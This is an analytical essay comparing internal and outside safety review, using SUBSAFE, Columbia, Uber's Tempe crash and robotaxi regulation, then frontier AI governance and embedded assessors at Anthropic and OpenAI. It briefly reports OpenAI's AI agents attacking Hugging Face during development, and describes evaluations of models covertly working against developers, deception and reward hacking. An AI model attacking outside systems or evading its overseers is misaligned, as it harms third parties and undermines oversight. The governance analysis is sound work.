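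False evidence can get through even this system. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, and her records looked like objective evidence throughout. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Verifiable evidence protects a reviewer only if someone repeats some of the measurements, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

Much of SUBSAFE's power comes from controlling a permission that managers need. It also helps that engineers understand how pipes and hulls fail and can specify what makes a good one. A safety function at an AI developer could adopt the same division of authority immediately, but it would have no comparable list of requirements to enforce.

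### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers refused. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. Columbia broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed the accident on NASA's organisation as much as on the foam. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. To do so, they needed the images that managers had refused. One engineer drafted an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible", but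 did not send it because he didn't want to bypass his superiors.

Staff from NASA's safety organisation attended the meetings but hardly contributed. The safety offices got much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The shuttle programme was also under pressure to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

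The investigators, who had studied SUBSAFE as a model, recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies, so that managers could no longer reclassify falling foam as routine. It would also independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

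NASA strengthened the role of its technical and safety officials. Soon after, in June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam could still come off part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted this and did not appeal. The shuttle flew safely in July.

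The written objections did not stop the launch, but they made a named person answerable for the decision, which nobody had clearly been in 2003. The safe landing is little evidence that Griffin was right, since a launch with a one in fifty chance of disaster would nearly always end safely too. Someone has to be able to accept a risk, or nothing would fly, but overruling the reviewers could become a habit, as accepting foam loss had.

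### Who can block a frontier AI model?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether the company's assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate and whether its plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. Under the version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it before the two decide. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report and the internal feedback afterwards. They must approve the report beforehand only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

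The policy doesn't set out what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or require the officer to be independent of the people building the models. Anthropic has given the post to co-founders, who presumably have a large stake in the company's success but may also be harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

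*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can then reverse that decision, but it has to learn of the problem from others, because the group cannot block a release itself even though it knows the evidence best.

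In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) found that the two accounts differed less on the facts than on how to describe them. Senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on biological, cyber and other risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, the people judging the risks still share a superior outside the product teams. But separate teams could more easily miss a danger that combines two fields, such as a model that hacks into a laboratory's equipment, than a single team could.

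It is harder to tell who could block a model at Google DeepMind. An earlier version of its safety framework named three councils, and a later one replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Two less prominent developers are clearer about who is responsible. G42, an Emirati company, has a governance board that includes its general counsel and head of technology risk. Naver, a South Korean company, leaves the final decision to its board of directors or the board's risk committee.

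Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The median score on risk governance was 20 per cent. Nine of the twelve scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and Anthropic scored highest, with 75 per cent. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent. Seven scored 10 per cent or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions. OpenAI's advisory group earned only 50 per cent on that criterion, partly because leadership can bypass the group.

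A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75 per cent on governance but only 28 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow good governance from older industries, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. That seems right, and it makes the low governance scores harder to excuse.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less than what they do. Anthropic's score is also based on a version of its policy that it has since replaced, although the Responsible Scaling Officer role remains.

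### What internal audit would check

An internal audit unit examines a company's controls and reports to its board of directors. Banks and listed companies have long had one. Unlike a safety board, it does not normally decide on a release, but checks whether the people who do are following a sound procedure. For example, an auditor could compare the safety approval and launch dates of a developer's last ten releases and ask who authorised any launch that came before its approval.

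*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audit into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do and whether its filters withstand attack. At the system level, they would check who can reach unreleased models, whether monitoring produces alerts that staff can act on, and whether the incident team can contain a problem. At the governance level, they would examine release gates, how staff raise concerns, and the controls on overriding a safety decision.

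Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, and its findings go out of date as people discover new attacks. Auditing governance is cheaper and its findings last longer, but an organization with good paperwork may still have bad practices. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had a risk register and written procedures for incidents but left a known weakness unrepaired. An audit of its documents alone could have given it a good report.

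Internal audits can also be too slow. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer would release three more models before the next audit. The researchers suggest adding continuous automated checks and rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. Even a rapid review would take up about half of the time between two releases.

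Developers would also have to decide whom to employ as auditors. In-house auditors can see sensitive files without taking them outside the company, but the public may not believe the auditors' findings. Auditors who come from the safety team may audit controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before they start auditing. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular questions. The chief auditor could keep the most secret material in-house, but the specialists would then have to trust the chief auditor's account of it.

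### Careers, shares and deadlines

Koopman imagines an engineer who has to decide independently whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The engineer's boss, the head of engineering, will get a huge bonus if the approval comes on time. The boss threatens to fire the engineer for refusing, hire someone who will approve, and make sure the engineer never works in the industry again. The engineer also has a family or health problem that makes losing the job a disaster. Koopman combines this many pressures for effect, and notes that in practice a small fraction of them would probably be enough to get the approval.

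The head of engineering may release a dangerous car even though a crash would expose the mistake. Koopman argues that everyone up to the chief executive may gain from an on-time launch, and that the crash may come after they have been paid. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a car has a 10 per cent chance of a serious crash in its first year and that the bonuses arrive after six months. The managers would then have about a 95 per cent chance of collecting their bonuses before any serious crash, but would certainly lose them by refusing to release the car.

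Koopman would use the same ambition to improve safety. If investors or directors require a favourable independent assessment before any release, managers who want to launch on time need the system to pass. They then have a reason to fix problems early, and can cite the requirement to defend a delay to their own superiors. But they also have a reason to pressure the assessor, so the rule works only if the assessor can safely refuse to pass the system.

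### Shared assumptions

Reviewers who are free to refuse approval may still miss the reasons to do so. People who work together for years come to believe the same things, as NASA's staff did about foam. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of serious faults. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, only 1 per cent of the faults get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared belief, more than 5 per cent get past both. A second reviewer with the same training and test results therefore adds much less safety than someone reading the organisation chart would expect.

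Waymo's methodology owners propose the targets for their own methods. They know the methods best but are also the least likely to notice that a method measures the wrong thing. Having different people write the safety case partly remedies this. An AI developer has a similar problem if its safety team relies on the same tests as the researchers who trained the model. The team may, in good faith, approve a model that has only learned to do well on those tests.

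### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in November 2019.

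The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the employee was looking at her phone. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made the system wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

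The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no staff with a background in safety management. It rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

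Several of these were deliberate choices that a competent internal reviewer could have questioned at the time. It took no unusual foresight to ask how the car would treat a person crossing in the middle of a block. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents, as The Information later reported. He had no power to ground them, and his warning went to the people running the programme. An independent safety function might have grounded the cars, or it might have given in to the same deadlines.

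### Conditions a reader can check

Outsiders can learn a lot about an internal safety function without seeing test results. The following questions are about the company's rules, which it could publish without revealing trade secrets.

| Condition | What to ask | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Do the reviewers get their orders and budget from someone with no launch to deliver? | NASA's safety offices depended on the programmes they checked for money |
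| Veto | If the reviewers refuse, can the release go ahead, and who can overrule them? | OpenAI's leadership can decide without its advisory group |
| Written opinions | Do the reviewers give their verdict in writing before the decision, and does the board receive it? | The engineer's email about Columbia stayed unsent |
| Protection from dismissal | Can the head of engineering or the chief executive remove a reviewer alone? | Koopman's engineer expects to lose the job for refusing |
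| Pay | Do the reviewers' bonuses or shares depend on the launch? | Stock options can become worthless if the launch slips |

A claimed veto needs the most careful reading, because a right to be consulted can look much like one in a press release. Koopman suggests that when a company cites an independent advisory board as proof of safety, journalists should ask whether the board can block a release until the company has dealt with all its concerns. An executive's power to overrule the reviewers is less worrying if the executive must give the board written reasons, because ignoring the reviewers is then a personal risk.

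Anthropic meets some of these conditions on paper. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, so many people could notice if the published version misled readers. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. The company promises to protect people who make such reports from retaliation. But an officer who refuses to approve a model is not reporting a breach, and the policy doesn't give the officer special protection from dismissal or cover how the officer is paid.

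Waymo's paper describes written reports from every methodology owner and a board that can refuse approval. But engineering and product divisions take part at every level, and the paper does not explain who can dismiss a board member or whether members' pay depends on expanding the service.

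## Is an internal check really stronger than an outside one?

An internal safety team can be a better or worse check on a release than an outside reviewer, depending on how much more the insiders notice and how much harder they find it to refuse approval. A small model shows how these differences trade off, and how much the insiders' advantage depends on a veto that management can't easily override.

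### A model with three numbers

Let $u$ be the chance that a system is unsafe before anyone reviews it. If it is unsafe, the reviewer notices the problem with probability $d$ (for detection). Having noticed it, the reviewer blocks the release with probability $r$ (for refusal). Safe systems always pass. An unsafe system then gets through with probability $1 - dr$, and the chance that an approved system is unsafe is

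$$\frac{u(1-dr)}{u(1-dr) + 1 - u}$$

Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems and 100 of them are unsafe, so $u$ is 10 per cent. An outside reviewer notices 40 of the unsafe systems and blocks 38. The other 62 unsafe systems go on sale with the 900 safe ones, so 6.4 per cent of the approved systems are unsafe. An internal reviewer notices 80 but, under pressure from colleagues and deadlines, blocks only 40. That leaves 60 unsafe systems among 960 approved ones, or 6.25 per cent.

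If the internal reviewer has a protected veto, meaning management can neither overrule nor punish a refusal, $r$ might rise to 0.9. The reviewer would then block 72 unsafe systems, and only 3.0 per cent of the approved systems would be unsafe.

| Who reviews the system | $d$ | $r$ | Unsafe systems approved, out of 100 | Chance that an approved system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 100 | 10% |
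| Outside reviewer | 0.4 | 0.95 | 62 | 6.4% |
| Internal reviewer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 6.25% |
| Internal reviewer with a protected veto | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28 | 3.0% |
| Internal reviewer without a protected veto, then an independent outside reviewer | as above | as above | 37 | 4.0% |

All the values of $u$, $d$ and $r$ are invented, so the tiny gap between 6.4 and 6.25 per cent is not meaningful in itself.

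None of these approvals is close to fully reliable. To reduce the chance of releasing an unsafe system from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a reviewer would have to notice and block about 99 of every 100 unsafe systems.

The developer's care before the review can matter more than the choice of reviewer. If only 1 per cent of submitted systems were unsafe, about 0.6 per cent of the outside reviewer's approvals would be wrong, a far smaller share than for the internal reviewer with a protected veto in the table. Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), cite Smith's testimony to the US Senate that a company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for the safety of its automated vehicles. In the model, a trustworthy company has a low $u$. But an outsider has to judge that trustworthiness, and an untrustworthy company will try to appear trustworthy.

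### Does weaker information make outside approval weaker?

An internal check is stronger if both reviewers are equally free to refuse. With $r$ at 0.95 for both, 2.6 per cent of the systems the insider approves are unsafe, compared with 6.4 per cent for the outsider. There is good reason to expect insiders to notice more. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence requires both testing and a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation. Insiders are better placed to have that understanding.

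A reviewer also can't block a release over a problem that nobody has noticed. If the outsider in the table blocked every unsafe system it noticed, it would still approve 60 out of 100, the same number as the insider who gives in half the time.

But the strength of a gate depends on $d$ multiplied by $r$. The insider in the table notices twice as many problems, so it can afford to be about half as firm. The two gates are equally strong when the insider's $r$ is

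$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.8} = 0.475$$

If pressure lowered the insider's $r$ to 0.3, 7.8 per cent of the approved systems would be unsafe, and the outsider would be the better check despite noticing half as many problems. The argument that outside approval is weaker because outsiders know less leaves out the effect of pressure. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

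Information and firmness also affect each other. A regulator that only suspects a fault will find it harder to defend a refusal in court than a regulator that has the test log, so poor access can lower an outsider's $r$ as well as its $d$. Inside a company, reviewers who expect management to overrule them may stop looking for problems, which lowers their $d$. The table's values could therefore be too high for either side.

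The value of 0.95 also assumes that the outsider can refuse a release. AISI, METR and SecureBio can't refuse one, so they have limited power, as insiders do, and they also know less than insiders. If an outsider notices 40 of the 100 unsafe systems and the developer holds back half of those, 80 are still released and make up 8.2 per cent of all released systems.

### When two checks share their evidence

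The table's figure of 4.0 per cent for two reviewers depends on the outsider being as likely to notice a problem the insider missed as one the insider found, which is seldom the case in practice.

Engineers call a single event that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. Koopman gives the example of the DC-10 airliner in *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an Embedded interview about his book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025). The DC-10 had three hydraulic lines for its flight controls so that it could lose one and still fly, but all three ran together. When a badly secured cargo hatch opened in flight, the sudden loss of pressure collapsed the floor, which cut all three lines.

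Reviewers can fail together if they rely on the same evidence. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the standard's independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts from within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. If those experts leave out a relevant test result, the safety case may still look complete to the assessor.

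Requirements can have gaps too. Koopman imagines a rental scooter whose software locks the brakes when the rider hasn't paid. The code may do what its designers intended, but if no requirement forbids stopping abruptly at speed, nobody will test for it. An outsider who checks the scooter against the company's requirements will approve it, just as the insiders did.

Koopman also served on submarines, where he saw a better arrangement. Before a submarine's first dive after leaving port, one person checks the position of hundreds of valves and openings, and then a second person repeats the whole check. The second person would catch a valve that the first had misread, an error that only reviewing the first person's checklist would not reveal.

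In the model, shared evidence makes the outside check weaker. Suppose the outsider still notices 40 of the 100 unsafe systems, but only ones that the insider had already noticed. The 20 that the insider missed all get through. The insider noticed another 40 but approved them anyway, and the outsider notices 20 of those and blocks 19. As a result, 41 unsafe systems go on sale instead of 37, and the chance that an approved system is unsafe rises from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent.

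This loss is small because the insider's main weakness was giving in, and an outsider who reads the insider's findings can correct that by acting on them. Even without a veto, such an outsider can disagree with the company, as METR did with Anthropic about Anthropic's own evidence.

The loss is much larger if the company holds back the findings it has overruled. If only half reach the outsider, about 50 unsafe systems get through and the figure rises to 5.3 per cent. If none do, the outsider blocks nothing that the insider let through, and the figure returns to 6.25 per cent. A customer who saw two approvals and assumed they were independent would think the risk was 4.0 per cent.

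With a protected veto, the insider blocks most systems in which it notices a problem, so 20 of the 28 unsafe systems it approves have problems it missed. An independent outsider would then reduce the risk from 3.0 to 1.9 per cent, but an outsider who relied on the insider's findings would reduce it only to 2.6 per cent. An outsider reviewing a company with a weak internal function therefore most needs to see the objections that management overruled. Where the internal function is strong, the outsider is more useful running tests the insiders did not think of.

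### What the model leaves out

**Public trust.** Calculating the risk with the formula requires knowing $d$ and $r$, but the public doesn't know how firm a company's reviewers are. Suppose internal reviewers have an $r$ of 0.9 at half of companies and 0.2 at the other half. Approvals from the first group are wrong 3.0 per cent of the time and those from the second 8.5 per cent. People who can't tell the groups apart should assume 5.9 per cent for both. A company with a strong internal function therefore gets little credit for it unless someone outside can confirm it. Shladover argues in *Scientific American* that the industry has to earn public trust by disclosing enough safety data for independent experts and regulators to vet. He also wants regulators to approve a company's safety case before deployment.

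An internal veto binds only one company, so a competitor can still release a system with the same fault. A regulator with legal authority can block both releases. A developer also can't reorganise a regulator or cut its budget, though it can lobby the people who can.

Real reviewers sometimes block safe systems. If the outside reviewer refused 5 per cent of safe systems, it would block 45 of them along with the 38 unsafe ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. Reviewers who know a system less well will probably make this mistake more often.

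Suppose an outside review delays a software update by 13 weeks, and the update, if safe, would prevent one serious injury a week. Nine updates in ten are safe, so each delay allows about 12 preventable injuries on average. Only 3.8 per cent of reviews block an unsafe update, so reviews reduce injuries overall only if an unsafe update would cause more than about 300 injuries before someone withdrew it. If the review took one week, that threshold would be about 24.

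Slow review is a common complaint about approval before release. A 2025 paper from the Gray Center, which studies American regulation, argues that slow type-approval regimes have held back automated vehicles in many countries. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* points out that developers can sometimes fix a safety problem in software within days of spotting it. Detailed engineering standards for such software would delay these fixes.

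### The case for relying mainly on insiders

Few people want internal reviewers to be the only check, but some safety regimes assign them most of the reviewing. The Columbia accident investigators proposed an independent authority inside NASA as a main remedy. UL 4600, which accepts an internal assessor, doesn't require a company to show any third party technical information from its safety case, according to Koopman's FAQ.

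The model gives this approach some support. Protecting the insider's veto reduces the risk from 6.25 to 3.0 per cent, while adding an independent outsider to an insider without a protected veto reduces it only to 4.0 per cent. On these figures, a developer that could make only one of these improvements should protect the veto.

Whoever grants an internal veto can usually take it back. NASA's administrator overruled his head of safety in 2006, and OpenAI's leadership can act without its advisory group. A company is most likely to remove a veto when it has the most to gain from a release, which is also when it most needs the veto.

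Supporters of internal review can answer that outsiders are open to pressure too, as the FAA's dealings with Boeing showed. They can also propose legal protection for internal reviewers, such as a ban on dismissing them for refusing a release. Someone outside the company would have to enforce this, so internal review would still depend on an outside check. But checking whether reviewers can actually block a release takes much less technical knowledge than checking whether a robotaxi is safe.

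### The case for checking insiders from outside

Koopman treats the choice between internal and external oversight as a separate question from independence, but he argues for independent oversight at two levels. In *Independence and Safety*, he writes that the design team needs independent oversight to make sure it gets safety right, and that the manufacturer needs it to make sure its safety team did not give in to incentives or bias when approving the release. He considers this a basic need for checks and balances, whatever people's intentions. In his testimony to Congress, he added that safety had required transparency and accountability in every industry he had worked with.

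Brundage and colleagues reach a similar position for frontier AI. They think publishing more information can't replace an outside audit, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also want private auditors, so that society doesn't depend entirely on governments being technically skilled and fast enough. In the model's terms, they want outsiders with a much higher $d$ than today's assessors and no stake in the release.

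A sceptic could object that outside assessors will mostly review evidence the insiders produced, and that insiders may become careless if they know someone else will check. Shared evidence can make a second approval worthless if the company withholds what its own reviewers found. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking that auditors choose their own measures and criteria rather than only validate the company's.

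Carelessness is a serious problem mainly for companies whose internal review was already good. With an independent outsider in place, the weak insider's $r$ would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.04 before the two together did worse than the insider had done alone. For an insider with a protected veto, a fall from 0.9 to below 0.69 would be enough. A regulator that introduces outside approval should therefore try to keep strong companies from weakening their internal safety functions.

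### The case for acting after release

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues in *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (2024) that regulators have to observe how vehicles drive in real traffic. Conventional standards can test a vehicle only in a controlled environment, but the important question, in Wansley's view, is how it handles unpredictable situations on the road.

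NHTSA already does some monitoring of autonomous vehicles after their release. According to Smith and Wansley, the agency ordered companies in 2021 to report serious crashes within a day and other crashes monthly, though it exempted some minor ones in 2025. If a company doesn't voluntarily recall a faulty system, NHTSA opens an investigation. The two sides exchange data and negotiate, and the company usually ends the matter by declaring a defect and changing its software. Wansley wants all crashes reported and every new vehicle to be able to send safety data and receive software updates remotely. Under this proposal, NHTSA would use recalls to make developers restrict where an unreasonably risky system can drive until they have safer code.

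Regulators disagree about whether to wait for such data. In 2022 a United Nations road safety forum adopted a resolution on the "need to take into account the relevant scientific evidence" when introducing new technologies. According to Smith and Wansley, the American delegation accepted this wording because they thought it meant rules should come after real-world data, while the Europeans accepted it because they thought it meant rules should come before.

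Wansley's other proposal, in *The End of Accidents* (2021), concerns liability. He observes that the most advanced automated vehicles are seldom to blame for a crash, but that when another road user makes a mistake, they often miss the chance to prevent the collision. If the company behind the automated vehicle escapes liability whenever the other person was negligent, it has little reason to prevent those crashes. Under what Wansley calls "contact responsibility", the company would be responsible for every crash in which its vehicle touches another vehicle, a person or property, whoever was at fault.

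Suppose a software improvement costs $2 million and would prevent 100 crashes that each do $50,000 of damage. It is worth making because it would prevent $5 million of damage. But if other drivers were negligent in 80 of those crashes and the company pays only for the remaining 20, the company saves just $1 million and has no financial reason to make the improvement. Under contact responsibility, the company saves the full $5 million.

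Fast action after release can prevent as much harm as a strong check before release. Suppose each unsafe system causes the same harm every week until someone withdraws it. Cutting the time to withdrawal from eight weeks to two reduces the total harm by 75 per cent. The internal reviewer with a protected veto, who blocks 72 of 100 unsafe systems, reduces it by 72 per cent. Doing both would reduce it by 93 per cent.

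The obvious objection to relying on an internal check is that people get hurt before regulators step in. The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a proposal to make manufacturers get NHTSA's approval for automated driving technology before vehicles using it can be sold. Smith and Wansley reply that regulators can't easily assess an automated driving system without observing it on the road for a long time, which is consistent with the statistics of testing. But they acknowledge that Arizona's light regulation may have contributed to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, and that regulators might have prevented it by asking Uber more about how it monitored its safety drivers. Regulators could have asked about this without any mileage data, so limited evidence before a release is a poor reason to ask no questions.

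There is also doubt about how well recalls and lawsuits work. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) concluded that recalls have no demonstrable effect on vehicle safety overall. That finding may not apply to robotaxis, because traditional recalls depend on owners bringing their cars in, while a robotaxi company can update its fleet remotely. But a remote update helps only if the new software fixes the fault, and Waymo's freeway recalls in June and November 2026 suggest that a fix can take more than one attempt.

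Koopman told Embedded that under current law a manufacturer faces essentially no consequences for a product defect unless the loss is more than perhaps $1 million or $10 million. Victims have to pay for an expensive case they might lose, and few lawyers will fund one over a single crash. He would let people sue the manufacturer for a computer driver's carelessness, as they can sue a person for careless driving. The court would ask what a careful and competent human driver would have done.

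Wansley's contact responsibility rule would make suing even easier, since the victim would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. But it would cover less. Koopman describes robotaxis that stopped in firehouse driveways and blocked fire engines. The rule would not apply to them because they touched nothing, though a careful human driver would have moved. *The Road to Optimal Safety*, a note in the New York University Law Review, argues that NHTSA could control crash risks better than liability can, by adapting its rules as crashes occur. The agency would have to build up technical and operational expertise to do this, so relying on regulators after release does not avoid the shortage of outside experts.

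All these methods suit robotaxis better than they suit the most dangerous uses of AI models. Cars have many minor crashes for each fatal one, which gives a regulator some warning. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first reported incident might be the catastrophe itself. The developer's ability to pay would also limit the threat of a lawsuit. California has required robotaxi companies to prove they can pay a $5 million judgment, which may be enough for one serious crash but would cover very little of the harm from a disaster that killed thousands.

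## Which designs make outside approval stronger?

Outside reviewers see too little, know too little, have reasons to be lenient and cannot run enough tests. Most proposals for stronger outside approval address one or two of these problems. For example, assessors who work inside a developer see more, and releasing a system in stages limits the harm from problems the tests missed. Few proposals would let outside reviewers refuse a release.

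### Assessors inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Embedded assessors are people who work inside a developer on these terms but belong to an outside body.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release. That is too late to address the risks of internal use, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the problem. Apollo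 Research has an interest in the argument because it tests models for covert misbehaviour and wants to do this kind of work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic announced in October that METR had started to get such access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what falls within each category. If it interpreted a category broadly, it could remove a great deal, and METR's main remedy would be to tell readers that something important was missing.

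In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). A year earlier, OpenAI's terms were much stricter. The contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated whatever they produced with an unreleased model as confidential.

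| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | The company's models and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
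| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests and transcripts, safety case documents |
| What the developer can remove | Anything in categories set in advance, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; nothing may appear about models used only internally |

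*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because risks from internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding assessors. But Transluce will send its complete findings, without management's redactions, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can reverse management's decision to release a model. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

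Conversations with staff are a weak point in the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. OpenAI has also approved in advance a list of employees the assessors can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These terms will probably make employees hesitate to share information that could embarrass OpenAI.

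Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

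Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This right places little burden on the developer and lets readers discount a finding if the assessor lacked the relevant records.

There is little evidence so far about how well embedding works. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed is the best example, and it produced a finding that the company's public risk report had not included. The OpenAI pilots have barely begun. Both companies chose their assessors and could presumably decline to renew the arrangements.

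### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently at the largest of the national banks it supervises. The examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records, and the OCC can order the banks to change their practices. The examiners' findings are mostly confidential. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can publish its findings but has no legal right to see anything and cannot order the company to do anything.

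In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

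The point about authority is right, and only a law or a binding contract could fix that problem. The point about closeness is harder to assess. In its November report on Anthropic, METR was blunt about the redactions and disagreed with the company about the company's own threshold, which a captured assessor would have been unlikely to do. But one report from early in the relationship is weak evidence that METR will still be independent years later.

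Legal authority does not stop regulators from growing too close to the companies they oversee. A US Senate investigation in 2004 found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's examiner in charge at Riggs Bank, in Washington, appeared to have become more of an advocate for the bank than a regulator. He had since taken a job there. Congress responded by barring senior examiners from working for a bank they had examined until a year after leaving the agency. OpenAI also has protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its assessors.

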